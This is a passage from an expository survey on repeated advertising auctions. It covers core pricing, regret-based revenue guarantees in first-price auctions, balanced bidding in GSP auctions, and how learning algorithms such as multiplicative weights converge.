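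A seller who holds the value reports could also skip the climb and calculate payments directly. *Fast Core Pricing for Rich Advertising Auctions* (2016) starts from any point in the core and increases the bidders' profits until it reaches a constraint, then repeats the process in another direction. The number of times it must find the best outcome grows only slightly faster than the number of bidders. On text ads from Microsoft's Bing search engine, its payments averaged almost twice the VCG revenue and almost 20% more than GSP revenue. But bidders cannot easily check the calculation that sets their payments, whereas in a utility-target auction each bidder decides how much profit to give up.

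### If reported values are false or keep changing

The theorems assume that bidders report their values truthfully, but a bidder may hesitate to reveal her values to a seller she meets every day. The pay-your-bid rule limits this danger, as the stand-off over reserve prices showed. Hoy and colleagues argue that a seller can also steer bidders towards competing on profit. Overture made its price cycles worse by offering software that automated the rise and fall of bids. They argue that an interface that adjusted the requested profit instead would restore stability, whether or not the reported values were true.

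The stability result seems to hold if each bidder sticks to one report and behaves as if it were true, because every step of the proof still works. But the revenue floor then depends on the reported values. If bidder C values outcome 2 at 6 but reports 4, she stops raising her bid at 4, and the seller is sure of only 4.

A more basic objection is that advertisers may not think in terms of profit. Wilkens, Cavallo and Niazadeh (2017), in *GSP*, argue that advertisers maximise the value they get, not value minus payment, and that the GSP auction is truthful for such bidders. If they are right, it is odd for the utility-target auction, which Wilkens helped invent, to ask advertisers for a requested profit, and advertisers have less reason to test lower bids as A3 requires. The seller's floor would probably be less affected, since it relies on losers raising their bids.

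Values may also change over time. When they do, requests that were envy-free may no longer be, and the bids start climbing again. Suppose ten advertisers each ask for $200 an hour and change their requests by $1 at a time. They can make at most 2,000 raises, which takes up to 33 hours at one raise a minute. If values change every few hours, the bids may never catch up. A larger step shortens the climb but weakens the revenue guarantee.

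### If bidders all move at once

The model lets only one bidder change her bid at a time. If several can change their bids at once, the revenue guarantee weakens only to a limited extent, as long as losers still move before winners. Bids then fall only when everyone is a winner, and revenue in those states meets the floor. If all n bidders cut their bids at once, the total bid for any outcome falls by at most nε, and bids then only rise until everyone is a winner again. In the example, simultaneous cuts by A, B and C from their final bids lower revenue from 6 to 5.

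Larger simultaneous changes can cause problems. In *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising*, Google researchers Lahaie, Schaeffer and Zhou (2025) examine a version of this problem for commercial breaks in online video, where several ads of different lengths compete to fill a fixed time. In auctions for a single ad, exchanges often tell bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won. The researchers ask what to tell bidders when several ads can win together. They compare the options using a method from Hoy and colleagues, in which bidders name the profit they want and the researchers track how the bids change.

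Suppose that a break lasts 30 seconds, that one 30-second ad and two 15-second ads are each worth 10 to their advertisers, and that all three advertisers bid 10. The short ads win together. Each could have won with a bid of almost zero if the other had stayed at 10, and both advertisers learn this from feedback based on VCG payments. If both lower their bids, the long ad wins the next round at 10. Its advertiser then learns that she can bid almost nothing, while the other two learn that they must raise their bids again, so the bids cycle from then on. The seller collects 10 and 20 in alternate rounds, so revenue stays at or above the second-price threat of 10, but the less valuable outcome wins half the time.

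Lahaie and colleagues avoid this by using the core. The seller recommends discounts that all the winners can take together, such as 5 each, and the short ads keep winning.

They then simulated 10,000 auctions of this type from an ad exchange's records, with three to five bidders in each. They treated the recorded bids as values and drew the opening requests at random. Cycles appeared only under VCG feedback, in 8.4% of auctions with three bidders, 1.3% with four and 0.2% with five. Core feedback led to convergence in over 99% of auctions, usually within about five rounds, and to an efficient outcome. The simulated bidders always followed the advice, so the result shows that the advice is consistent but not that real advertisers would take it. The advice also requires the seller to tell bidders much more than whether they won.

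### If bidders follow the rules only some of the time

Hoy and colleagues call strict adherence to the rules "clearly unrealistic". They leave open whether other patterns of delay would lead to other equilibria, whether the guarantees still apply if the rules hold only on average, and which rules bidders actually follow.

The example of A and B partly answers the question about delays. When B always gave way before A, the bids settled on a different split with the same revenue. Other work on cooperative games, where groups of players share their joint earnings, finds that fairly equal splits can emerge without a rule like A4. Nax and Pradelski (2012), in *Evolutionary dynamics and equitable core selection in assignment games*, study markets where players are matched in pairs and know very little about each other. The learning process they study selects a part of the core that can naturally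 be interpreted as fair. Nax (2015), in *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange*, studies players who divide a fixed sum and adjust their demands using only their own past payoffs. Every split remains possible, but the players divide the sum almost equally most of the time. Neither setting is an auction, so these results make the egalitarian outcome more plausible but don't show that advertisers would reach it.

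With two bidders and one item, losers need to be quicker than winners only on average, rather than always as A2 requires, for the seller to get an average price near the floor. The price can still fall below the floor in some rounds. Suppose Ann and Beth again value the item at 10 and 7, and the next change is a raise by the loser with probability p and a cut by the winner otherwise. While the price is below 7, the sum of the two bids rises by 1 with probability p and falls by 1 with probability 1 − p. If p is above one half, the bids drift up towards the floor and sometimes dip below it. When p is three quarters, each further step down in the sum is a third as likely as the one before. If p is below one half, the bids drift towards zero.

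Randomness can also replace the order of moves if players have more information. Hamed and Shamma (2023), in *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games*, activate one player at random at each stage. She picks some other players at random, asks how much each of them wants, and works out whether the group could earn enough to meet everyone's demands plus one extra step for herself. If so, the group forms and she raises her demand by that step. If not, and she belongs to no group, she lowers her demand by one step. They prove that if the core is not empty, play reaches it with probability one and stays there.

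Play can stay there because a player raises her demand only after checking that the group can meet it. A winner under A3 lacks this information and finds out by losing. The proof also doesn't limit how long convergence takes or guarantee anyone a minimum payoff along the way, so it would offer a seller less than A1 and A2 do.

*Attraction of the Core and the Cohesion Flow* (Laplace Mermoud, 2025) notes that relatively little is known about the core's ability to attract play, outside one type of step-by-step process. The paper proves that the core attracts every starting point under a continuous process that keeps shifting payments towards dissatisfied groups. In the utility-target auction, by contrast, only individual bidders respond, and they do so in steps.

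Budgets break the rules more systematically, because a loser who has run out of money cannot raise her bid. The survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) describes a 2007 proof by Borgs and colleagues that first-price bids converge even with budgets, provided that the bids are disturbed by small random changes. It also cites work from 2024 in which simple bidding algorithms produced complex behaviour, so bids can follow a complex path even when each bidder follows a simple rule.

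Finding out which rules bidders follow takes data. Laboratory auctions for packages of items offer a related test, because the theory there also depends on losers not giving up early. *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom) shows that an auction with rising prices reaches core allocations if losing bidders bid up to their limits and everyone bids aggressively on the packages that matter for the result. Bidding up to one's limit is close to what A1 requires of a loser, but under A1 she does not need to know which packages matter, because in a utility-target auction a single lower request raises her bid on all the outcomes she values enough.

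## What low regret implies for revenue in first-price auctions

The guarantees so far require losers to raise their bids before winners cut theirs, but bidding software may not follow that order. Low regret is a different kind of condition, based on a bidder's earnings over many rounds rather than the order of moves. A bidder has low regret if she has earned nearly as much as any single fixed bid would have earned her. Roughgarden and colleagues consider this a more reasonable assumption than equilibrium when each auction is small and only total earnings matter. In that setting, the bidder can experiment and use past rounds as a guide.

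In a repeated first-price auction for one item, low regret guarantees the seller about 26% of v2, the second-highest value, on average. Low swap regret, a stricter condition, guarantees nearly all of v2, although the proven bound on how long this takes can be large.

### Regret and swap regret

Let u_t(b) be the utility a bidder would have had in round t if she had bid b and everyone else had bid as they did. Let b_t be the bid she actually made. After T rounds,

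regret = max over b of Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t),

swap regret = max over δ of Σ u_t(δ(b_t)) − Σ u_t(b_t),

where the sums run over the T rounds and δ is any rule that assigns a replacement to each possible bid.

Suppose Ann values the item at 10, bids are whole numbers, and ties go to her rival, who bids 1, 1, 5 and 5 in four rounds. Ann bids 2, 4, 6 and 6 and earns 8 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 22. With a single fixed bid she could have earned at most 16, by bidding either 2 or 6 every time, so her regret is 16 − 22 = −6. But replacing her bid of 4 with 2 would still have won that round and earned her 2 more, so her swap regret is 2.

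Swap regret is always at least as large as regret, because "always bid b" is one of the replacement rules. Both measures ignore how rivals might have responded to different bids.

A bidder can keep regret low without knowing anything about her rivals' values. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the standard methods. One picks a bid at random each round and favours bids that would have earned more in the past. If there are m possible bids and utilities lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret per round is at most

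2 √(ln m / T),

whatever the rivals do. The corresponding limit for swap regret is 2 √(m ln m / T). With 101 possible bids and a million rounds, the limits are about 0.004 and 0.043. Randomness is essential, since in the worst case any deterministic rule has a regret of at least half a unit per round.

These limits assume that after each round the bidder can work out what her other bids would have earned. In a first-price auction, she can do this if she learns the highest rival bid. There are also versions for bidders who see only their own result, but those bidders learn more slowly.

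### The record of play as an equilibrium

Suppose somebody writes down all the bids from T rounds and then draws one round at random. The draw gives a joint distribution of bids. If Ann switched to a fixed bid b, her average gain under this distribution would be

(1/T) × [Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t)] ≤ regret / T.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of bids from which no bidder gains on average by switching to one fixed bid. If each bidder's regret per round is at most ε, no bidder can gain more than ε on average from such a switch, so the distribution of bids over the rounds is an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Computing Sparse Equilibria and Lower Bounds* (2023) describes this link as folklore.

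The same argument works for swap regret, with b replaced by δ(b_t), where δ gives the replacement for each bid. In a correlated equilibrium, no bidder can gain by changing her bids, even if she chooses a different replacement for each one. So if every bidder has low swap regret, the record is an approximate correlated equilibrium.

This holds even if the bidders don't coordinate, because their bids can be correlated through responding to the same history. The bids also don't have to settle. Hartline gives the example of two players in a variant of rock-paper-scissors who keep choosing the best reply to each other's last move. They cycle through the same six combinations forever, yet the record of their moves approaches a correlated equilibrium. A revenue floor that holds in every such equilibrium therefore also applies, on average, to bidders who never stop changing their bids.

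### Why low swap regret secures the second-highest value

Feldman, Lucier and Nisan prove in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* that the price in a correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction is never below v2, the second-highest value. Suppose instead that v2 is 7 and the lowest price that ever occurs is 4. At least one of the two bidders with the highest values then wins no more than half of the rounds with a price between 4.00 and 4.10.

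That bidder could replace every bid of 4.10 or less with 4.11 and keep her higher bids unchanged. She would then win all the rounds in question. Each extra win would earn her at least 2.89, and in the rounds she was already winning she would pay at most 0.11 more. The extra wins are at least as frequent as the old ones, so she would gain. The bids were therefore not a correlated equilibrium.

The replacement works because it applies only to her low bids. If she had to bid 4.11 in every round, she would lose every round with a higher price, and the switch might not increase her profit.

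In a correlated equilibrium, only bidders with the highest value win, and the price lies between v2 and v1. This holds even if some bidders bid above their values. If nobody does, the price is exactly v2.

### Why low regret alone secures only 26%

Suppose Ann and Beth both value the item at 1. Let F(x) be the share of rounds in which the price is at most x, and let α be the lower of their average utilities.

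If that bidder switched to a fixed bid just above x, she would win whenever the price had been x or less, and earn about 1 − x each time. In a coarse correlated equilibrium this cannot be an improvement, so

(1 − x) F(x) ≤ α, or F(x) ≤ α / (1 − x).

Low prices can therefore occur only so often. The average price is the area above F, which gives

revenue ≥ ∫ from 0 to 1 − α of [1 − α/(1 − x)] dx = 1 − α + α ln α.

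The item is always worth 1 to the winner, so revenue and the two utilities add up to 1. Revenue is thus at most 1 − 2α, and exactly 1 − 2α if the bidders earn the same. Combining the two inequalities gives

1 − 2α ≥ 1 − α + α ln α, so ln α ≤ −1 and α ≤ 1/e.

The lower bound on revenue falls as α rises, reaching its minimum of 1 − 2/e (about 0.264) at α = 1/e.

Revenue can be this low. Suppose that in each round Ann and Beth both bid the same amount, drawn from F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x) for x up to 1 − 1/e, and each wins half the time. Both bid zero in 37% of rounds, and the price never exceeds 0.63. Each earns about 0.37 per round. Either bidder would also earn about 0.37 by switching to any fixed bid between 0 and 0.63, because a higher bid wins more often by exactly enough to offset the higher price.

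Swap regret is large in this case, because Ann would win every round and double her earnings to about 0.74 if she always bid slightly more than she did. Low regret does not rule out this pattern because regret is measured only against fixed bids, and a fixed bid higher than all of hers would be much too high in the cheap rounds.

Feldman and colleagues extend the 26% floor to any number of bidders with any values. They reassign every win by a bidder outside the top two to one of the top two, keeping prices the same. The top two then earn at least as much as before, and a fixed bid would earn them no more than before. The result is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium with two bidders, so its revenue is at least 1 − 2/e of v2.

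### More bidders or a stronger favourite

The floor rises quickly if several bidders share the highest value. With n bidders who all value the item at 1, the lowest earner gets α, and revenue is at most 1 − nα. The limit on F does not change, so

1 − nα ≥ 1 − α + α ln α, which gives α ≤ e^(1−n)

and revenue ≥ 1 − n e^(1−n).

Feldman and colleagues state the same bound as 1 − n/e^(n−1) and show that it is exact.

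| Bidders with value 1 | Lowest possible average revenue | Share of rounds at a price of zero in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.01% |

With more bidders, each wins less often and so has more to gain from a fixed bid that wins most rounds. Prices have to be high to make that bid unattractive.

A large gap between v1 and v2 also helps the seller. Suppose Beth values the item at 1, Ann values it at v, and nobody bids above her value. Ann can win every round by bidding just above 1, so she has to earn at least v − 1 on average. That is possible only if she loses at most a fraction 1/v of rounds. Beth's average utility is then at most 1/v, and the limit on F from her side gives

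revenue ≥ 1 − 1/v − (ln v)/v.

This is 67% of v2 if Ann's value is ten times Beth's and 94% if it is a hundred times Beth's. Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue approaches v2 in this way even if bidders may bid above their values.

With a smaller gap, the item can go to a bidder who values it less. In one example, Alice's value is 1 and Bob's is 2. Alice wins in 4% of rounds, when Bob's bid happens to be very low, and the average price is about 0.91. Neither could do better with a fixed bid. In the worst case, the winner's value averages 81% of the highest value if nobody bids above her own value, and 63% otherwise. The revenue floor is 26% in both cases.

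None of these revenue guarantees holds in second-price auctions. In the earlier example, with values of 2 and 1 and bids of 2 and 0, revenue is zero even though neither bidder has any regret or swap regret.

### Four bids that cut revenue by half

Bidders can keep prices low with only four bid levels, rather than a carefully chosen continuous distribution. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two bidders who each have value 1. In each round, both make the same bid of 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, and they use each amount in a quarter of the rounds. Ties are broken at random.

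The average price is (0 + 0.46 + 0.64 + 0.73)/4 = 0.4575. Each bidder wins half the time and earns (1 − 0.4575)/2, or about 0.271 per round. With bids in cents, only four fixed bids need checking, because each is the lowest that wins a given share of rounds outright.

| Fixed bid | Rounds won | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 4 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 2 in 4 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3 in 4 | 0.263 |
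| 0.74 | all | 0.260 |

All four earn less than 0.271. A bid that only ties in some rounds earns even less, so neither bidder has any external regret. The seller gets less than half of v2. A bidder who added one cent to each of her bids would earn about 0.53, so swap regret is about 0.26 per round.

If the bidders go through the four bids in ascending order, prices rise and then collapse, much as they did in Overture's auctions. The collapse breaks the rule that losers never lower their bids. A bidder who noticed the pattern could win every round, but her regret is measured only against the earnings of fixed bids, so it doesn't include this missed opportunity.

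Low-regret software could produce this pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan describe two programs that each follow an agreed schedule of bids until the other departs from it, then switch to a standard learning algorithm. Each program has low regret against any opponent, and together they can sustain any coarse correlated equilibrium. Feldman and colleagues note that the lost revenue can be seen as self-sustaining implicit collusion.

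Two programs are unlikely to arrive at such a schedule by accident, so revenue with ordinary software is probably above the 26% floor. But the regret condition alone cannot guarantee more than that. For a higher guarantee, the seller needs either bidders with low swap regret or some knowledge of how the software works.

Low swap regret is a more demanding condition than low ordinary regret. According to *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (2021), the known algorithms for it are considerably more complex. Bidders as a group also have little reason to want it. In the four-bid example, bidders with equal values keep more than half of the item's value, but they would keep almost none of it if they all had low swap regret.

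Some common algorithms satisfy a condition between the two. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) studies bidders who use online gradient ascent, the bid-shifting algorithm described earlier. In the long run, such a bidder has no regret about certain swaps as well as about fixed bids. For example, she would not gain by replacing every bid in some set with a random bid from outside it. If the permitted bids are evenly spaced and at least three bidders share the highest value, this condition rules out everything except Nash equilibria. With only two such bidders, the result depends on how the permitted bids are spaced.

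### How many rounds the guarantee needs

After a finite number of rounds, bidders still have some regret, which lowers the revenue floors, though the 26% floor falls only slightly. If regret per round is ε, the bound on low prices becomes F(x) ≤ (α + ε)/(1 − x), and the same steps give revenue of at least about 0.264 − 2ε for two bidders of value 1. With bids in whole cents and the regret bound for a million rounds, the floor is about 0.25. Regret causes roughly half of this drop, and the restriction to whole cents causes the rest.

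The higher floor for low swap regret is more sensitive. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, allow bids of 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and assume that nobody bids above her value. If swap regret per round is at most ε, they prove that

average revenue ≥ v2 − 3/k − 2εk².

The loss of a few bid steps is unavoidable. With k = 10, two bidders of value 1 and ties broken at random, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 0.8, which puts revenue two steps below v2. Each earns 0.10 on average, and would earn the same by bidding 0.9 and winning every time.

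The term 2εk² determines the waiting time. The best algorithms reduce swap regret per round to the order of √(k/T), so shrinking this term to a small d takes on the order of k⁵/d² rounds. With k = 10 and d = 0.1, that is ten million rounds, or about three hours if an auction takes place every millisecond. With k = 100 and the same d, it is a trillion rounds, or about 32 years.

Extending the argument of Feldman and colleagues to approximate equilibria gives a much worse result. The argument shows first that prices below half of v2 are rare, then that prices below three quarters of v2 are rare, and so on, halving the remaining gap to v2 each time. Each of the roughly log k stages multiplies the error by about k, so the number of rounds needed grows like k raised to a multiple of log k, which is faster than any fixed power of k.

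### Adding up the gains from higher bids

Ipsen and Skoulakis avoid the stages by treating the problem as a linear programme. The unknowns are the shares of rounds in which each combination of bids occurs. The average price and a bidder's gain from replacing one bid with another are both weighted sums of these shares. The lowest possible revenue is the smallest average price for which no bidder gains more than ε from any such replacement.

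They don't have to solve this programme to bound its answer. It is enough to find a set of replacements whose combined gain is large whenever the price is low, a technique known as dual fitting. They take the two bidders with the highest values and count every replacement of a bid by a higher one, up to v2 − 2/k. If G is the combined gain from all these replacements in one round, then whatever the bids were,

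G ≥ v2 − price − 3/k.

Suppose k = 10, Ann and Beth both value the item at 1, and they bid 0.5 and 0.3. The replacement bids go up to 0.8. Ann already wins, so bidding 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 would cost her an extra 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, which adds up to a loss of 0.6. Beth would still lose at 0.4, tie at 0.5 for an average gain of 0.25, and win at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for gains of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which adds up to 1.15. So G is 1.15 − 0.6 = 0.55, well above the 0.2 that the inequality requires. The winner's losses and the loser's gains largely cancel, but the loser gains more whenever the price is well below v2.

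Averaging over all rounds gives

average price ≥ v2 − 3/k − average G.

Each replacement gains at most ε on average, and there are fewer than 2k² of them, so the average of G is at most 2εk².

Allowing a gain of ε for each replacement separately makes the bound looser than necessary, because one swap rule can change all of a bidder's bids at once. The rule "add one step to every bid, except those that would go past v2 − 2/k" gains at most ε in total, and the same holds for adding two steps, three steps, and so on. Fewer than k such rules per bidder cover all the replacements, so the average of G is at most 2εk. The waiting time then falls to the order of k³/d² rounds. For k = 100 and d = 0.1, that is about 28 hours of auctions instead of 32 years.

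The true waiting time may be even shorter. In the worst example that Ipsen and Skoulakis construct, two bidders of value 1 both bid 1 in a share 1 − ε of rounds. In the remaining rounds they make equal bids, spread evenly over the lower levels. Revenue is 1 − ε/2 − ε/(2k), so the loss from regret does not grow with k. They conjecture that the worst-case loss is of this order in general. If so, about k/d² rounds would be enough, or 10,000 for k = 100 and d = 0.1.

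Some algorithms are faster when every bidder uses the same one, because swap regret per round then shrinks nearly in proportion to 1/T. Ipsen and Skoulakis calculate that with n bidders the algorithm in the 2021 paper needs about k⁶n/d rounds, which is fewer than k⁵/d² only if d is below 1/(kn). A later algorithm needs about k²n/d rounds, which is 2,000 for two bidders with k = 10 and d = 0.1. Sellers cannot count on this speed when bidders choose their own software.

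### Simulated bidders with low swap regret

Ipsen and Skoulakis also simulated bidders who all use a standard low-swap-regret algorithm. With k = 10 and three bidders, they set the highest value to 1, the lowest to 0, and the middle one to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. In every case average revenue rose above v2 − 0.1 much sooner than the theory guarantees. They then set the two highest values to 1 and compared k = 10, 30 and 50. Finer grids eventually produced more revenue but took longer, as the bound predicts.

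In another experiment, each bidder's value was 0 or 1 with equal probability in every round, and each bidder ran a separate copy of the algorithm for each value. The proof does not cover this case. With two to five bidders, average revenue approached the expected second-highest value, which rises from 0.25 with two bidders to about 0.81 with five. With two bidders, the bids also came close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Bidders with value 0 bid 0, and those with value 1 spread their bids between 0 and 0.5 with nearly the predicted frequencies.

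These runs support the conjecture that the waiting time is shorter, but they test only one algorithm against copies of itself. The proven bound covers any mixture of bidding methods with low swap regret, including methods that bidders might design to keep prices down.

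## What particular bidding rules and algorithms earn for the seller

Low regret alone guarantees a first-price seller only about 26% of v2, but an analyst who knows which rule the bidders use can often rule out the worst cases and work out what the seller will earn. Revenue depends heavily on the auction format. When two bidders with values of 1 and 0.5 use one popular learning algorithm, the seller earns about 0.5 in a first-price auction and about 0.27 in a second-price auction.

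### Balanced bidding in the GSP auction

In a GSP auction, an advertiser pays the next bid below her own, so many different bids would win her the same slot at the same price. *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2007) studies a rule for choosing among them, called balanced bidding, in which an advertiser assumes that the other bids will stay as they are.

1. She finds the slot s that would earn her the most. If it gets c(s) clicks at a price of p(s) each, it earns her c(s) × (v − p(s)).
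2. She bids the amount b at which she would be equally happy with the slot above at a price of b:

c(s) × (v − p(s)) = c(s−1) × (v − b).

If the top slot is best for a bidder, she bids halfway between its price and her value. If no slot would earn her a profit, she bids her value.

The second step balances two risks. If she bids much more, the advertiser above can drop just below her and leave her paying almost her own bid for the higher slot. If she bids much less, the advertiser below can easily overtake her.

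The three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2 compete for slots with 200 and 100 clicks an hour. They start from the worst equilibrium for the search engine, with bids of $10, $2 and $0 and revenue of $400 an hour. The $2 advertiser updates first. She can't profit from either slot, so she bids $2. The $4 advertiser can earn $200 an hour from the second slot at $2 a click. She would earn the same from the top slot at $3 a click, so she bids $3. The $10 advertiser keeps the top slot and bids $6.50. Revenue is now $800 an hour, the same as under the VCG mechanism, and nobody wants to change her bid.

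Balanced bidding always has exactly one fixed point, at which every advertiser pays her VCG payment. These are the payments that Edelman and colleagues had singled out, but whether bids reach that point depends on when advertisers update them.

| Who updates | Two slots | Three or more slots |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Bids converge | Bids may cycle for ever |
| One advertiser at a time, in a fixed order | Bids converge | Bids may cycle for ever |
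| One advertiser at a time, in random order | Bids converge | Bids converge with probability one |

In one cycle, three slots get 300, 200 and 100 clicks, and four advertisers value a click at $1.61, $1.60, $1.59 and $1.00. The first three bid about $1.30 and the last bids $1.00. Because the top slot costs about $1.30 a click, each of the first three tries to win it by bidding about $1.45. Once the top slot costs about $1.45 a click, the third slot is a better buy for all of them, so they return to bidding about $1.30.

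The search engine earns $749 and $825 in alternate rounds, an average of $787, compared with $778 at the resting point. This cycle doesn't reduce its average revenue, although other cycles might.

*On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions* (2007) explains why bids converge when advertisers update in random order. From any set of bids, some sequence of updates leads to the resting point, and a random order eventually contains that sequence. The proven bound on the convergence time is very loose, but bids converged quickly in simulations. A cautious version of the rule, in which advertisers never aim for a higher slot than the one they have, converges even if everyone updates at once.

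An advertiser who follows either version has to know the price of every slot, which is much more information than whether she won. Her choice within the range of bids that win the same slot also matters, because if advertisers always choose the highest bid in that range, or always the lowest, their bids almost never have a fixed point.

### Best responses in other auctions

Balanced bidding is a best-response rule, meaning that each bidder does as well as she can against the current bids. Nisan, Schapira and colleagues (2011), in *Best-response auctions*, prove that repeated best responses lead to the VCG outcome in GSP auctions and in sales of several items to bidders who each want only one. They also prove that a bidder whose rivals all follow such a rule does best to follow it herself, rather than hold back in anticipation of their reactions.

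The cycle with three slots shows that the result cannot cover every way of choosing among equally good bids. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, describe a related theorem by the same four researchers. It covers games in which one can keep crossing out strategies that are never a best response until each player has one left. Once every player has moved, the first strategy crossed out is no longer played. Each further round of moves removes the next one, whatever the order of moves. Players may have to follow a set rule for choosing between equally good responses.

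Ferraioli and Penna study players who usually best-respond but occasionally make mistakes. They construct a game in which each player wants to cooperate only if everyone before her in a line does, so one mistake can spread to the end of the line. With an unfavourable order of moves, players are almost never at the equilibrium, even though the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially with the number of players. The game is not an auction, and players still converge to the equilibrium if mistakes are rare enough for the given order of moves. But a proof that players converge when they always best-respond may not hold when they occasionally make mistakes.

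Best responses can also undo a seller's attempt to charge more. *On Nash Dynamics of Matching Market Equilibria* (Chen and Deng, 2011) studies a seller who sets the highest prices at which every buyer is content with what she gets. Suppose two items are worth 10 and 6 to the first buyer, 8 and 4 to the second, and 3 and 2 to the third. If the buyers report these values, the seller charges 8 and 4 and earns 12. The buyers then have reason to lower their bids. Under one particular best-response rule, the prices end at 6 and 2, the lowest at which every buyer is content, and the seller earns 8, again the VCG revenue.

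### Learning from average payoffs

A best response depends only on the latest bids, whereas most learning software uses the whole history. A large class of it is mean-based, meaning that it rarely uses bids whose past average payoff is clearly worse than another's. More exactly, let a(b) be the average utility that bid b would have earned so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever some other bid b′ has

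a(b′) − a(b) > γ,

it uses b with probability at most γ in the next round. The threshold γ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go by.

The simplest example, Follow the Leader, always uses the bid with the best average. The best known is multiplicative weights, which works as follows.

1. Give every possible bid a weight of 1.
2. Pick a bid at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights.
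3. After the auction, work out the utility u that each bid would have earned.
4. Multiply each bid's weight by e^(ηu), where η is a small number called the learning rate, and go back to step 2.

A bid's weight is therefore e raised to η times its total utility so far. Suppose a bidder values an item at 4, can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3 in a first-price auction, and loses ties. Her rival always bids 1, and η is 0.5. In each round a bid of 2 would earn 2, a bid of 3 would earn 1, and the others would earn nothing. Her probability of bidding 2 starts at 25%, rises to 43% after one round, and reaches 99% after ten.

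If the rival then raises her bid to 2, only a bid of 3 earns anything. But the total for a bid of 2 is already 20, while the total for a bid of 3 is only 10 and takes ten more rounds to catch up. A bidder with this software eventually raises a losing bid, but the longer she has been winning, the longer it takes.

### Why the losing bidder stops learning

Suppose Ann values an item at 1 and Beth values it at 0.5. Both use multiplicative weights with the same learning rate in a second-price auction, and neither may bid above her value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that Ann ends up winning every round at an average price below Beth's value. In their simulation the price averages about 0.27, a little over half of Beth's value.

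At first both bid at random. Beth's best bid is 0.5, so its weight never falls below that of any other bid, and she uses it regularly. When she does, any bid above 0.5 would earn Ann more than a lower one. Ann's weights on low bids therefore shrink quickly, and she makes only a limited number of low bids however long the auction runs.

Beth's weights change only while Ann is still bidding low. After that, every bid Beth could make would earn exactly zero, so the update multiplies all her weights by 1. Her bids stay spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. An even spread would average 0.25, and her average is slightly higher because of the few rounds in which her higher bids won.

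More rounds do not help, because Beth gets no further information. She also has almost no regret, since no fixed bid would have earned her anything once Ann had moved up. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the loss to be smaller, though not necessarily small, in real advertising auctions, where many advertisers with different values take part. They also point out that the low price gives owners a reason to enter false values into their software.

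The same algorithm earns the seller much more under the first-price rule, where Beth's unused weight on high bids does not matter as long as Ann has to keep outbidding her.

| Auction with two multiplicative-weights bidders | Values | Average revenue | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, one item | 1 and 0.5 | about 0.27 | 0.5 |
| First-price, one item | 1 and 0.5 | about 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GFP, slots with 1 and 0.5 clicks | 1 and 1 | about 0.47 | 0.5 |

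In the GFP auction, the two bidders make almost identical bids that rise and fall together without settling, and this lets them keep slightly more than they would in equilibrium.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a more general result for the first-price auction. If two bidders use any mean-based algorithms with low regret, and the long-run frequencies of their bids settle, then the bidder with the higher value almost always wins and pays within a few bid steps of v2. They conjecture that for multiplicative weights the result holds without assuming that the frequencies settle.

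The mean-based property rules out the pattern in the earlier example, where two bidders both bid 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, although low regret allows it. A fixed bid of 0 would have earned only about half as much there as a fixed bid of 0.01, because it can win only by a tie. The other three amounts also earn less than a bid one cent higher, so a mean-based bidder would almost never bid any of the four.

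### Exploration and changing values

*Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies second-price auctions in which truthful bidding does emerge. The bidders also use mean-based algorithms, but they begin with a long phase of purely random bids, and each bidder gets a new random value in every round.

Ann's random bids alone would give Beth much of the information she lacks. While Ann bids at random between 0 and 1, her bid falls between 0.40 and 0.50 about a tenth of the time, and then a bid of 0.50 earns Beth about 0.05 more than a bid of 0.40. This advantage averages 0.005 per round, or 500 in total over 100,000 random rounds. With a learning rate of 0.01, Beth's weight on 0.50 would then be about 150 times her weight on 0.40.

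When values change between auctions, bidders keep getting new information after this phase, because a bidder who loses one auction may have the highest value in the next. In a first-price auction with two bidders and uniformly distributed values, the same method leads bidders to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bids half her value.

With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the proof requires about 7.7 million rounds of random exploration to guarantee truthful second-price bids with 99% probability in the long run. Bids converged much faster in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Still, a seller cannot count on bidders to bid at random for long, because they lose money while doing so.

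### How first-price bids climb

*Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with fixed values and no initial exploration by bidders, the outcome of a first-price auction depends on how many bidders share the highest value. The paper assumes that values and bids are whole numbers, ties are broken at random, and bidders always bid below their value.

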